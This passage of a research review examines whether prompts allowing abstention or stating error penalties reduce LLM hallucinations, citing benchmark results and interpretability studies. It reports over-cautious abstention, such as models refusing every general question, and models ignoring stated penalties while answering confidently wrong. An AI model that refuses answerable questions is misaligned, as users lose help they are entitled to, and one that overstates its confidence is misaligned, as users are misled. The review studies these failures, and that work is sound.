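| Llama-3-8B, SimpleQA-Verified | 5% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 0% → 100% | 95% → no answers |

Gemini had the most moderate trade-off. On PopQA, it gave 8 fewer correct answers and 21 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. GPT-5 mini became far more cautious on PopQA, giving nearly 90% fewer wrong answers but also half as many correct ones.

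GPT-5 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA-Verified fell from 87% of all questions to 13%, almost entirely because it answered less often. The answers it still gave were wrong 82% of the time, with a margin of error of six points, so they were hardly more trustworthy than before. It also lost more than three quarters of its few correct answers. There was little sign that it had skipped the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

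With this prompt, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, answered only about 30 of the 14,267 PopQA questions and none of the SimpleQA-Verified ones. It could have answered many more correctly, since it had said "I don't know" to over 99% of the PopQA questions that it got right when it gave its best guess. Counting only wrong answers would therefore make the prompt look almost perfectly effective against hallucination.

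The request for a best guess may have contributed to the abstentions, because the model could say "I don't know" and still give an answer. An ordinary user who doesn't make that request would get only the "I don't know", so permission to abstain might, on its own, lead to fewer abstentions.

As in Moon's experiments, the effect of "say so if you don't know" seems to depend heavily on the words around it. The full I-CALM prompt contains nearly the same permission, along with the confidence score, the points and the five principles. With that prompt, Llama-3-8B answered 45% of the PopQA questions and got about half of those right. Removing the request for a confidence score cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%, so asking for a score seems to reduce needless abstention.

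The effect must also depend on how often the model already abstains. Encouraging abstention could help a model that hardly ever does so, but it could make a model useless if it is already as cautious as ChatGPT Astra was in the Arctic science test.

Every question in PopQA and SimpleQA-Verified has a known answer. Permission can also help when the question itself is faulty. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, OLMo 7B, a small open model, replied that he began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939. That example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rested on false premises, some left out necessary details, and others asked about matters of opinion or things that nobody knows.

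Without special instructions, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions that called for it, averaged across the datasets, and a version of DeepSeek R1 did so on 46%. The researchers counted pointing out a false premise or asking for clarification as abstaining. They wrote a long system prompt instructing the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient, and to question the user if a request was nonsensical, underspecified or based on an incorrect assumption. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, and the share of abstentions that were unwarranted did not rise significantly.

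The prompt described the faults to look for, so the result supports giving a model more specific permission than "say if you don't know". The result doesn't show which part of the prompt helped, or how much the prompt reduced each kind of error. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small changes would be hard to trust. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

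One example suggests why permission might work. The researchers deleted the background from a mathematics problem about a sliding ladder, including the ladder's length. The reasoning model s1.1 noted that the length was missing and considered whether the user had forgotten it. It then tried several lengths and chose one of the multiple-choice answers, as if it had to give one. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a system prompt can fix the underlying weakness in how models reason about uncertainty.

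### Permission compared with an outside check

The strongest results for an instruction come from a small experiment with supplied texts. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions each. Ten questions had an answer in the accompanying text. Ten had no text or an irrelevant one, ten had two contradictory sources, and ten had a text on the right topic that lacked the answer. The last ten were unanswerable and came with a demand for a confident reply. A perfect model would answer ten questions and abstain on 40.

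One condition added a system prompt that told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Another left the prompt alone and put an automatic gate between the model and the user. The gate used three measurements:

- **Agreement (A):** the share of three separate replies that gave the most common answer.
- **Stability (P):** how far the wording of the reply matched the reply to a paraphrased question.
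- **Support (C):** the share of the reply's main words that appeared in the supplied text.

From these it calculated a support deficit, S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and blocked the reply if S was above 0.55. The table gives the number of correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions, in that order.

| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10, 19, 21 | 9, 0, 41 | 10, 10, 30 | 9, 0, 41 |
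| GPT-4o | 10, 15, 25 | 9, 0, 41 | 10, 9, 31 | 9, 0, 41 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10, 25, 15 | 9, 3, 38 | 10, 12, 28 | 9, 2, 39 |

The instruction reduced hallucinations from 38% and 30% of questions to zero for the two GPT-4o models, and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gate reduced hallucinations much less, but without losing any correct answers. With the instruction, each GPT-4o model abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10% over-cautious abstention, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Zero hallucinations in 50 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Hintsanen also tried only one wording of the instruction.

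The gate failed mainly on contradictory sources. Both GPT-4o models usually picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, in words that appeared in the text, so all three measurements looked good. The gate let through seven of those ten answers from each model. The instruction stopped all ten, presumably because it made the models check whether the evidence settled the question.

A second test shows that the same instruction can easily make models abstain too often. Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and left the space for evidence empty. Any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one. No model abstained on any question without the instruction, but with it GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62.

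Hintsanen treats this as a test of whether the models obey the rule, and the two newer ones obeyed it perfectly. But these questions have answers, and the models presumably knew some of them. A developer who puts such a rule in a system prompt could end up with a chatbot that summarises documents carefully and refuses every general question. The gate had the same problem, since its support score was always zero with no text to match, and it blocked at least 98 of the 100 replies from every model.

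Using both methods takes about 22 model calls per question. In the 50-question test, GPT-3.5-turbo produced one fewer hallucination with both methods than with the instruction alone, and the other two models' results were the same either way.

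## Stating a required accuracy or a penalty for errors

The instruction "Say so if you don't know" doesn't specify how sure a model must be before it answers. A user can set a threshold, as in "answer only if you are at least 75% sure", or state a penalty for errors, as in "a wrong answer loses 3 points". If models followed such requests, users could choose an error rate to suit the task.

### How a penalty sets a confidence target

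Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

An abstention earns nothing, so answering pays whenever this is above zero, which means whenever

p > t, where t = λ/(1 + λ)

This t is the confidence target, the probability of being correct above which the model should answer. Solving the formula for λ gives the penalty for a given target: λ = t/(1 − t). For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain even though the answer is probably right.

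| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Average points, 60% chance of being right | Average points, 95% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99 | −39.0 | −4.0 |

The top row is all-or-nothing grading, which makes every guess worthwhile. The 50% row is AA-Omniscience's net score, which rewards any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

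Other scoring scales give the same rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining when p is above t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) subtracts t from all three scores. At a target of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15, an error loses 0.85 and an abstention earns 0.

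These scales also rank models identically. Let C, W and A be the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The version that rewards abstention gives a score of C + tA. Since A = 1 − C − W, this equals

t + (1 − t)(C − λW)

The second bracket contains the score with penalties. Multiplying it by a fixed positive number and adding another can't change which model scores higher.

In the worked example from the section on testing, the model got 60% of questions right and 35% wrong without an instruction, and 48% right and 12% wrong with one. At a 75% target, the penalty version gives a score of −0.45 without the instruction and 0.12 with it, and the reward version gives 0.64 and 0.78. A model that always abstained would score 0 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second, and only the model with the instruction scores higher than that. A model scores higher than constant abstention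 exactly when the percentage of its answers that are right is above the target. Here that percentage was 80% with the instruction and 63% without.

All this assumes the model has a reasonable estimate of p. A scoring rule gives the model a reason to use an estimate but doesn't supply one.

### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Tests that penalize errors usually apply the penalty after the model has replied, so the model can't take it into account. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the question. Their prompt began "Answer only if you are >75% confident" and then listed the points for each outcome. According to Moon, the version they posted set the penalty for a 75% threshold at 2 points instead of 3. A 2-point penalty corresponds to a 67% threshold, so anyone who copied that prompt gave the model two different thresholds.

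The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, calls a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric" question. The prompt instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the target, and states how much credit an abstention receives. Kalai and colleagues switched to credit for abstaining because they think it is easier to understand. If abstaining gets 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. At a target of zero, the prompt instructs the model never to abstain and to make its best guess.

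That last instruction had a large effect on GPT-5 mini. On SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, it got 16% right and 21% wrong with no rule, and abstained on 63%. When told never to abstain, it got 22% right and 77% wrong. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, compared with more than four in ten of those it had given before, so it had evidently been abstaining on questions it was more likely to get wrong. The older o4-mini already answered nearly everything, and the same instruction hardly changed its results.

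For their main case study, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, at targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, each increase in the target made the model abstain more. The table gives each model's score, with the same replies' score without a stated rule first. (The first figures in the last two columns are approximate, because they come from each model's rounded accuracy and net score. The second figures in those columns are the paper's results as Moon quotes them.)

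| Model | 50% target | 75% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 → 0.46 | −0.1 → −0.05 | −1.8 → −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 → 0.18 | −0.8 → −0.31 | −3.5 → −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 → 0.22 | −0.9 → −0.17 | −3.7 → −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 → 0.14 | −0.5 → −0.20 | −2.3 → −1.01 |

Stating the rule improved every score. In the first column, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, whereas withholding answers at random would have pulled it towards zero. This suggests that the models chose sensibly which answers to withhold. At 75% and 90%, however, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

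The scores also limit how many wrong answers the models can have given. At the 90% target, Claude Opus 4.5's score means that C − 9W = −1.01, where C and W are the shares of all questions it answered correctly and incorrectly. It got 46% right when told to guess and is unlikely to have got more right when told to be careful, so W is probably between 11% and 16%. The same calculation works for the other models.

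| Model | Wrong, of all questions, no rule | Wrong, of all questions, 90% target | Right, of questions answered, no rule | Right, of questions answered, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 17–25% | 72% | at most 74% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 15–20% | 53% | at most 71% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 13–19% | 51% | at most 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 11–16% | 55% | at most 74% |

Asking for 90% certainty reduced hallucinations by roughly half or more for every model except Gemini. But the answers were still right less than 90% of the time, so a user who took the number literally would have trusted them far too much. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may come closer to the target.

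Kalai and colleagues designed the study to answer a different question, which was whether stated rules would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination. Their example was a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When they measured accuracy alone, the check looked harmful, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's score from 71% to 61%. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every target. They concede that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold, which is a weakness of open rubrics.

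### Penalties of up to 100 points

Two other studies found that models mostly ignored the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test called RiskEval and ran it on ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty of up to 100 points for an error. A penalty of 100 corresponds to a target of 99%, but the prompt stated only the penalty, so a model had to work out the target itself. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions).

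The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed, and it shouldn't have, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. The table shows some of the results for Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided each score by 1 + λ to make the penalties comparable. A model that always abstained would score 0.

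| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

A model can score −0.85 on this scale only if it answers at least 85% of all questions wrong. GPT-5 nano did badly in another way, by answering when it estimated about a 50% chance of being right and the penalties required more than 90% certainty.

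Wang and colleagues conclude that models have information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The last column supports this, because applying the target to each model's stated confidence removed most of the losses. But these scores are easy to improve on, since a program that always abstained would have beaten all ten models, with or without the correction. The stated confidence was also inaccurate on these questions. Gemini 3 Flash's differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. If a model's stated confidence is 89%, answering is consistent with it at any penalty up to about 8, so part of the failure is in the confidence estimate and not in the decision to answer. On GSM8K, where the models were nearly always right, applying the target changed little and made GPT-5 nano's score slightly worse, because its stated confidence was too low.

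The prompt may have contributed to the low abstention rate. The scoring rule was immediately followed by "Provide your best answer in your own words", which sounds like a request to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to abstain if the model wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They offered "I don't know" as a reply and compared penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points with a prompt that mentioned no points. On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the models gave about 70,000 replies across all conditions and never chose "I don't know". Depending on the model, 6% to 36% of the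 medical answers were wrong.

A model can come close to abstaining and still answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did on a GSM8K question with a 5-point penalty for errors. The question asked for two people's total salary after both had received a raise, but gave the size of only one raise. DeepSeek-V3's response covered the ambiguity and the possible loss, described "I don't know" as the safest reply and included it in the required format. The response then continued with "But if forced to choose..." and gave a wrong figure as the final answer.

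Results differed on the 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, where GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% with no penalty and 20.8% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models still abstained far less than the rule requires, since a penalty of 100 justifies an answer only at 99% certainty. But the increases contradict the paper's broader claim that prompts can't override the habit of answering. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the harder questions made uncertainty more visible to the models.

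An earlier experiment also found that models respond to a stated penalty. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Wu, Tam and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and a letter for refusing. The scores for correct and wrong answers were 1 and −8, 1 and −4, 4 and −1, or 8 and −1. If refusing earns nothing, these correspond to accuracy targets of 89%, 80%, 20% and 11%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse under the last two pairs. According to Moon, the leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but their choices didn't maximise the score. The models chose better when Wu and colleagues posed the decision by itself, or had the model answer, estimate its confidence and calculate the expected points in separate steps.

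### Whether a model follows the number

A model that abstains more when the prompt contains a target may be responding to the number or just to the word "abstain". Moon's experiments separate the two. Moon lists three things that a model needs if it is to follow a target profitably:

1. Abstaining has to be an available reply.
2. The model has to compare the target with a probability of being correct.
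3. It needs a usable estimate of that probability, and its decisions have to depend on it.

Moon tested four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) at three stages of post-training, making 12 versions in all. The main rule was the one from the *Nature* paper. The next table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained under different wordings. Wordings that include a target all set it at 75%.

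| Wording | Abstained |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 4% |
| The *Nature* rule | 20% |
| The *Nature* rule, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| The rule as points, with 3 off for a mistake | 24% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
| No target, only a request to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 55% |
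| No target, only the line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 54% |
| The *Nature* rule and the "I abstain" line together | 91% |

A plain request to admit ignorance, with no number in it, produced more than five times as many abstentions as the request to answer only if more than 75% sure, which is the one an ordinary user would probably type. The "I abstain" line both gives the model words for abstaining and restricts the format of its answer, and Moon's design can't fully separate these effects. Supplying the words seems to matter more, since a request for brevity alone lowered abstention.

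Raising the target from 50% to 90% did not make the models abstain more often. With the "I abstain" line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, though it had little room to rise because the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lower target. Without the line, they abstained on only 24% of questions at the lower target, and the higher target reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

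Individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model declines a question at a 50% target because its confidence in an answer is below 50%, it should also decline that question at 90%. Using five targets and the *Nature* rule alone, Moon found that the models broke this principle on an average of 13.5% of questions. For the final version of OLMo 3, the figure was 40%. Some of these reversals could be noise, and the stated target might itself change the model's confidence, so the 13.5% doesn't measure only failures to follow the rule.

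With the "I abstain" line, such reversals were rare. A model could abstain on nearly every question and still be following the rule if it estimated that nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. Those estimates would be far too low, because a better estimate of the models' chances, described below, justified answering 46% of the questions at that target.

Moon then removed the need for the model to estimate anything. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer when the target is 75% and abstain when it is 90%. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where a model that followed the rule exactly would get 1 and one that ignored the target would get 0.

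The final version of OLMo 3 switched from abstaining to answering at 55% when the target was 50%, and at only 68% when the target was 90%. Tulu 3's switching point moved in the wrong direction. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't fully isolate the comparison for them. When Moon posed the same choice without a real question or answer, the average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Wu and colleagues' models also chose better when the decision was presented on its own.

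Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did apply the target fairly well when the prompt supplied the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, even these models abstained only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points more under the higher target.

The evidence about which questions the models declined is weaker. Moon compared their decisions with P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "True" when it is shown a proposed answer in a new conversation and asked whether the answer is correct. On average, the models discarded about seven more correct answers per hundred abstentions than they would have by declining the questions with the lowest P(True). But the difference varied widely between models and depended on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts, and Moon calls the comparison fragile.

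### Applying the target outside the model

A program can also use P(True) to enforce the target. Moon first had each model answer every question, then used replies with known grades to convert P(True) into a realistic probability of being correct. The program released an answer only if that probability was above the target. The table compares this method with the *Nature* rule plus the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions.

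| Target | Coverage, prompt | Coverage, program | Right, of questions answered, prompt | Right, of questions answered, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

With the prompt, the chatbot answered about 8% of questions at every accuracy target, and a little over 80% of those answers were right, whether the user had asked for 50% or 90%. The program did adjust to the target. When the target was higher, it answered fewer questions and got a larger share of them right, though it fell just short of 90% at the highest target.

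The program earned clearly more points than the prompt only at 50%, where the prompt led the model to withhold many answers worth giving. At 75%, Moon found no clear difference between the two. At 90%, the program had a small advantage, but both methods scored about the same as abstaining on every question.

These results also overstate the program's performance, because Moon set the conversion with graded answers to the same group of questions. When Moon set it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, the program became overconfident. At a 75% target it answered 29% of the PopQA questions, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right, so it did worse than both the prompt and a policy of always abstaining. When Moon set the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the prompt at a 50% target. Without any conversion,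 P(True) was so overconfident that the program again did worse than always abstaining at a 75% target. A reliable cutoff therefore requires graded examples that resemble the questions users will ask.

### Why some studies found a response

The five experiments differ in their models, their questions and the way they offered abstention.

| Study | Models | Questions | How the prompt offered abstention | Effect of higher stakes |
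|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models of 2025 | Short factual questions | Told to abstain below a stated probability | More abstention, with one exception |
| Wu and colleagues | Leading models of the time | Multiple choice | A letter for refusing | More refusals |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 11 models of 2024 and 2025 | Mathematics, medicine, science | "I don't know" as a reply or fifth option | More abstention by some models on science, almost none elsewhere |
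| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, several of them small | Mathematics, science, very hard exam questions | "ABSTAIN" in the scoring rule, then a request for the best answer | Almost none |
| Moon | Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters | Short factual questions | The *Nature* rule, with or without an "I abstain" line | Almost none, or slightly less abstention |

Model size appears to matter. Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, with the same rule that Kalai and colleagues had used on the original SimpleQA. None of them abstained detectably more at a 90% target than at a 75% target. The questions were nearly the same and the wording was identical, so the different outcome is most likely due to the models. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model also responded more to the target when the prompt supplied the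 probability. But the leading models also had newer training and reasoned before answering, so size may not be the cause.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because a single model can respond to penalties on one test and not on another. GPT-4o reacted to penalties on GPQA but never abstained on MedQA. Both tests were multiple choice with the same extra option, so the difference probably comes from the difficulty or subject of the questions. GPT-5 mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with no penalty stated, but on Humanity's Last Exam it answered more than half of all questions wrong even at penalties of 10 points or more. SimpleQA tests facts that a model either recalls or doesn't, whereas a model can reason its way to a plausible answer on an exam question. That may make it harder to detect that the answer is a guess, though none of these experiments tests this directly.

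The multiple-choice format can still affect the result because it presents refusing as one more option to select. Wu and colleagues' models responded in that format, as did GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Moon notes, however, that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a target of 10%.

Telling a model it may abstain often has more effect than the penalty for errors. Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and varied both the penalty and the instruction about abstaining. According to Moon's summary, the instruction had the larger effect. This is partly to be expected, because a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 0.5, 1 or 2, which gives accuracy targets of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that hadn't detected the missing option had little reason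 to abstain at any of these penalties. In a related result from Zong and colleagues' I-CALM experiments, a reward for abstaining affected the models' choices far more than the penalty for errors did.

Kalai and colleagues told the models when to abstain and stated the target as a percentage. The two studies with penalties of up to 100 points left the models to work out the target, and both also asked for an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues' prompt ended with "You should provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", even though abstaining was usually the best choice at high penalties. Moon's small models abstained about equally often whether the prompt gave points or a percentage, so converting one to the other is not the main obstacle for small models. It is unknown whether the conversion is an obstacle for the leading models, because none of these studies gave the same leading model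 both versions at several targets and reported how its abstentions changed.

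## What an instruction changes inside the model

Some models abstained on nearly every question because of one added line, while others ignored a penalty of 100 points. Explaining this requires looking at what the words of a prompt act on. Yoav Goldberg (2024), in *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, proposed an answer about a month after Apple's prompts came to light. His first reaction to Apple's line was that it was silly, but he came to think that it could work under two conditions:

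1. Something inside the model has to differ between recalling a fact and improvising one, and it has to be something that can influence the reply.
2. Training has to have linked the words "don't hallucinate" to that internal difference.

Goldberg thinks the second condition is easy to meet if the first holds, because developers can train a model on contrasting examples of good and bad replies. He guesses that recent commercial models were trained this way, though he has no records to show it. As evidence for the first condition, he cites experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it was "lying" or whether a question had no answer.

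A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that a system that only processes symbols can't connect them to reality. On this view, no adjustment to the text can reveal which of many possible worlds is the real one. If two worlds had identical written records but the same man had a different birthday in each, a model trained on those records would be the same in both worlds, so no instruction could make it right about his birthday in both.

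The objection is correct about errors in the records. If every source gives the wrong birthday, a model will probably repeat it confidently, whatever the user asks. But whether a model has a record of a person is a fact about the model, so it doesn't need access to the world to detect that a record is missing. Goldberg's first condition requires only this kind of detection.

Goldberg also wonders why users should have to ask, if developers could train models to avoid hallucinations all the time. He suspects that there are side effects. An obvious candidate is that models would withhold some correct answers, as they did in the experiments on permission to abstain.

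### Whether recall and improvisation look different inside

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the difference between known and unknown names inside three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that express a model's internal activity as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

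Across all four subjects, some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one component responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to a made-up player named Wilson Brown and to "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these components while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activity as it runs. Strengthening the "unknown" component made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Removing that component's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects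 were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were also about twice as large as the activity they modified, so the results show what the components can do when they are strengthened far more than usual.

The components also affect how the model retrieves facts. Parts of the model called attention heads carry information from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" component made these heads take less information from the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

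Ferrando and colleagues found the components in the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot, and the same components controlled whether the chatbot declined to answer. They conclude that chatbot training reused an existing mechanism. Google's report on Gemma 2 says the training included examples that encouraged refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. This is close to what Goldberg described, except that the training linked the signal to declining in general rather than to a particular instruction.

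Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, has a related mechanism that makes it decline by default. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active whenever a user asks something, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no definite record of him. When researchers activated the features for known answers, it named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. These interventions also had to be strong, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan.

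A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about that person, and recognition alone can stop it from declining to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Its features for known names were weakly active, presumably because Karpathy is well known, and they held back its tendency to decline. When researchers suppressed those features enough, Haiku declined. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, it said without any intervention that it couldn't name a paper. This may help explain invented references, which Kalai and Vempala's theory of pretraining leaves open. It also suggests that the instruction "say so if you don't know" will work worst on questions about obscure details of famous people.

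### Signals in text that a model reads

Other researchers have trained probes, small programs that learn from labelled examples, to detect hallucinations from a model's activity while it reads a finished text. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues did this in *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) with Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval, a set of questions with true and hallucinated answers. Their best probe classified 94% of the answers correctly. Guessing would get about half right, and when prompted to say whether the answers contained hallucinations, Llama itself got 60% right and GPT-4o got 65%.

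So Llama's internal activity contained much more information about these answers than its replies did when it was asked about them. But some of the gap may come from the probe's training. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn the style of a dataset's made-up answers, while a model judging from a prompt has had no chance to learn it. On FAVA, where the task was to detect whether a text contained at least one hallucination, the best probe was right 68% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "no".

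In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had a Gemma 2 model read a document followed by a sentence about it, and used a probe to predict whether the document supported the sentence. They measured the probe's accuracy with F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The probe scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles, but only 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicted something earlier, such as a bald character going for a haircut. In one comparison of model sizes, the largest version of Gemma 2 reached 0.84 on the stories.

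GPT-4.1 wrote the unsupported sentences in the news sets after being told to add a plausible invented detail. These could be easier to detect than a model's ordinary mistakes. However, O'Neill and colleagues report that pushing a model along the same internal direction while it wrote could raise or lower the share of unsupported statements. So these models, at least, have an internal signal that an instruction such as "use only the attached document" could change.

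### Whether the words reach the signal

A model can meet Goldberg's first condition and fail the second. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes this in Llama 3.1 8B. The model clearly represents how answerable a question is, but this representation is separate from its tendency to abstain.

Prompts can certainly change a model's internal activity in ways related to fabrication. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", which represent character traits as directions in that activity, and one of their traits was hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later study of how to control such traits, defines this persona as fabricating facts or details to seem more knowledgeable or confident when the model is uncertain. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains how to construct the vector:

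1. Give the model the same questions with two kinds of system prompt, one that encourages it to hallucinate and one that simply encourages it to be helpful.
2. Filter the replies to get one set that shows the trait and one that doesn't.
3. Record the model's activity at every layer for both sets, take the average of each, and subtract one average from the other.

The resulting vector is essentially the change that an instruction to fabricate makes in the model's internal activity. Adding the vector to that activity can elicit hallucinations, so an instruction does change something inside the model that affects fabrication.

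It is less clear that "do not hallucinate" pushes the model in the opposite direction. The comparison prompts asked only for helpfulness, so the method doesn't measure the effect of asking for fewer fabrications. A model that fabricates on request may also differ internally from one that makes a mistake.

### Four experiments on confidence and abstention

The most direct evidence on requests to abstain comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B, all from 2024 or 2025, on 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice. The four options for each question were the correct answer, a similar wrong answer and two less plausible wrong answers. For a question about who won an engineering award, the options included Linus Pauling and "Golden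 Gate".

**Phase 1** measured confidence. The models had to choose one of the four options and could not abstain. Kumaran and colleagues used a separate set of 1,000 questions to rescale the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, so that it matched how often such answers were right. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

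Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer and that "It's better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. The first column of figures is from Phase 1 and the rest are from Phase 2.

| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
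| GPT-4o | 64% | 30% | 13% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 42% | 31% | 27% | 57% |
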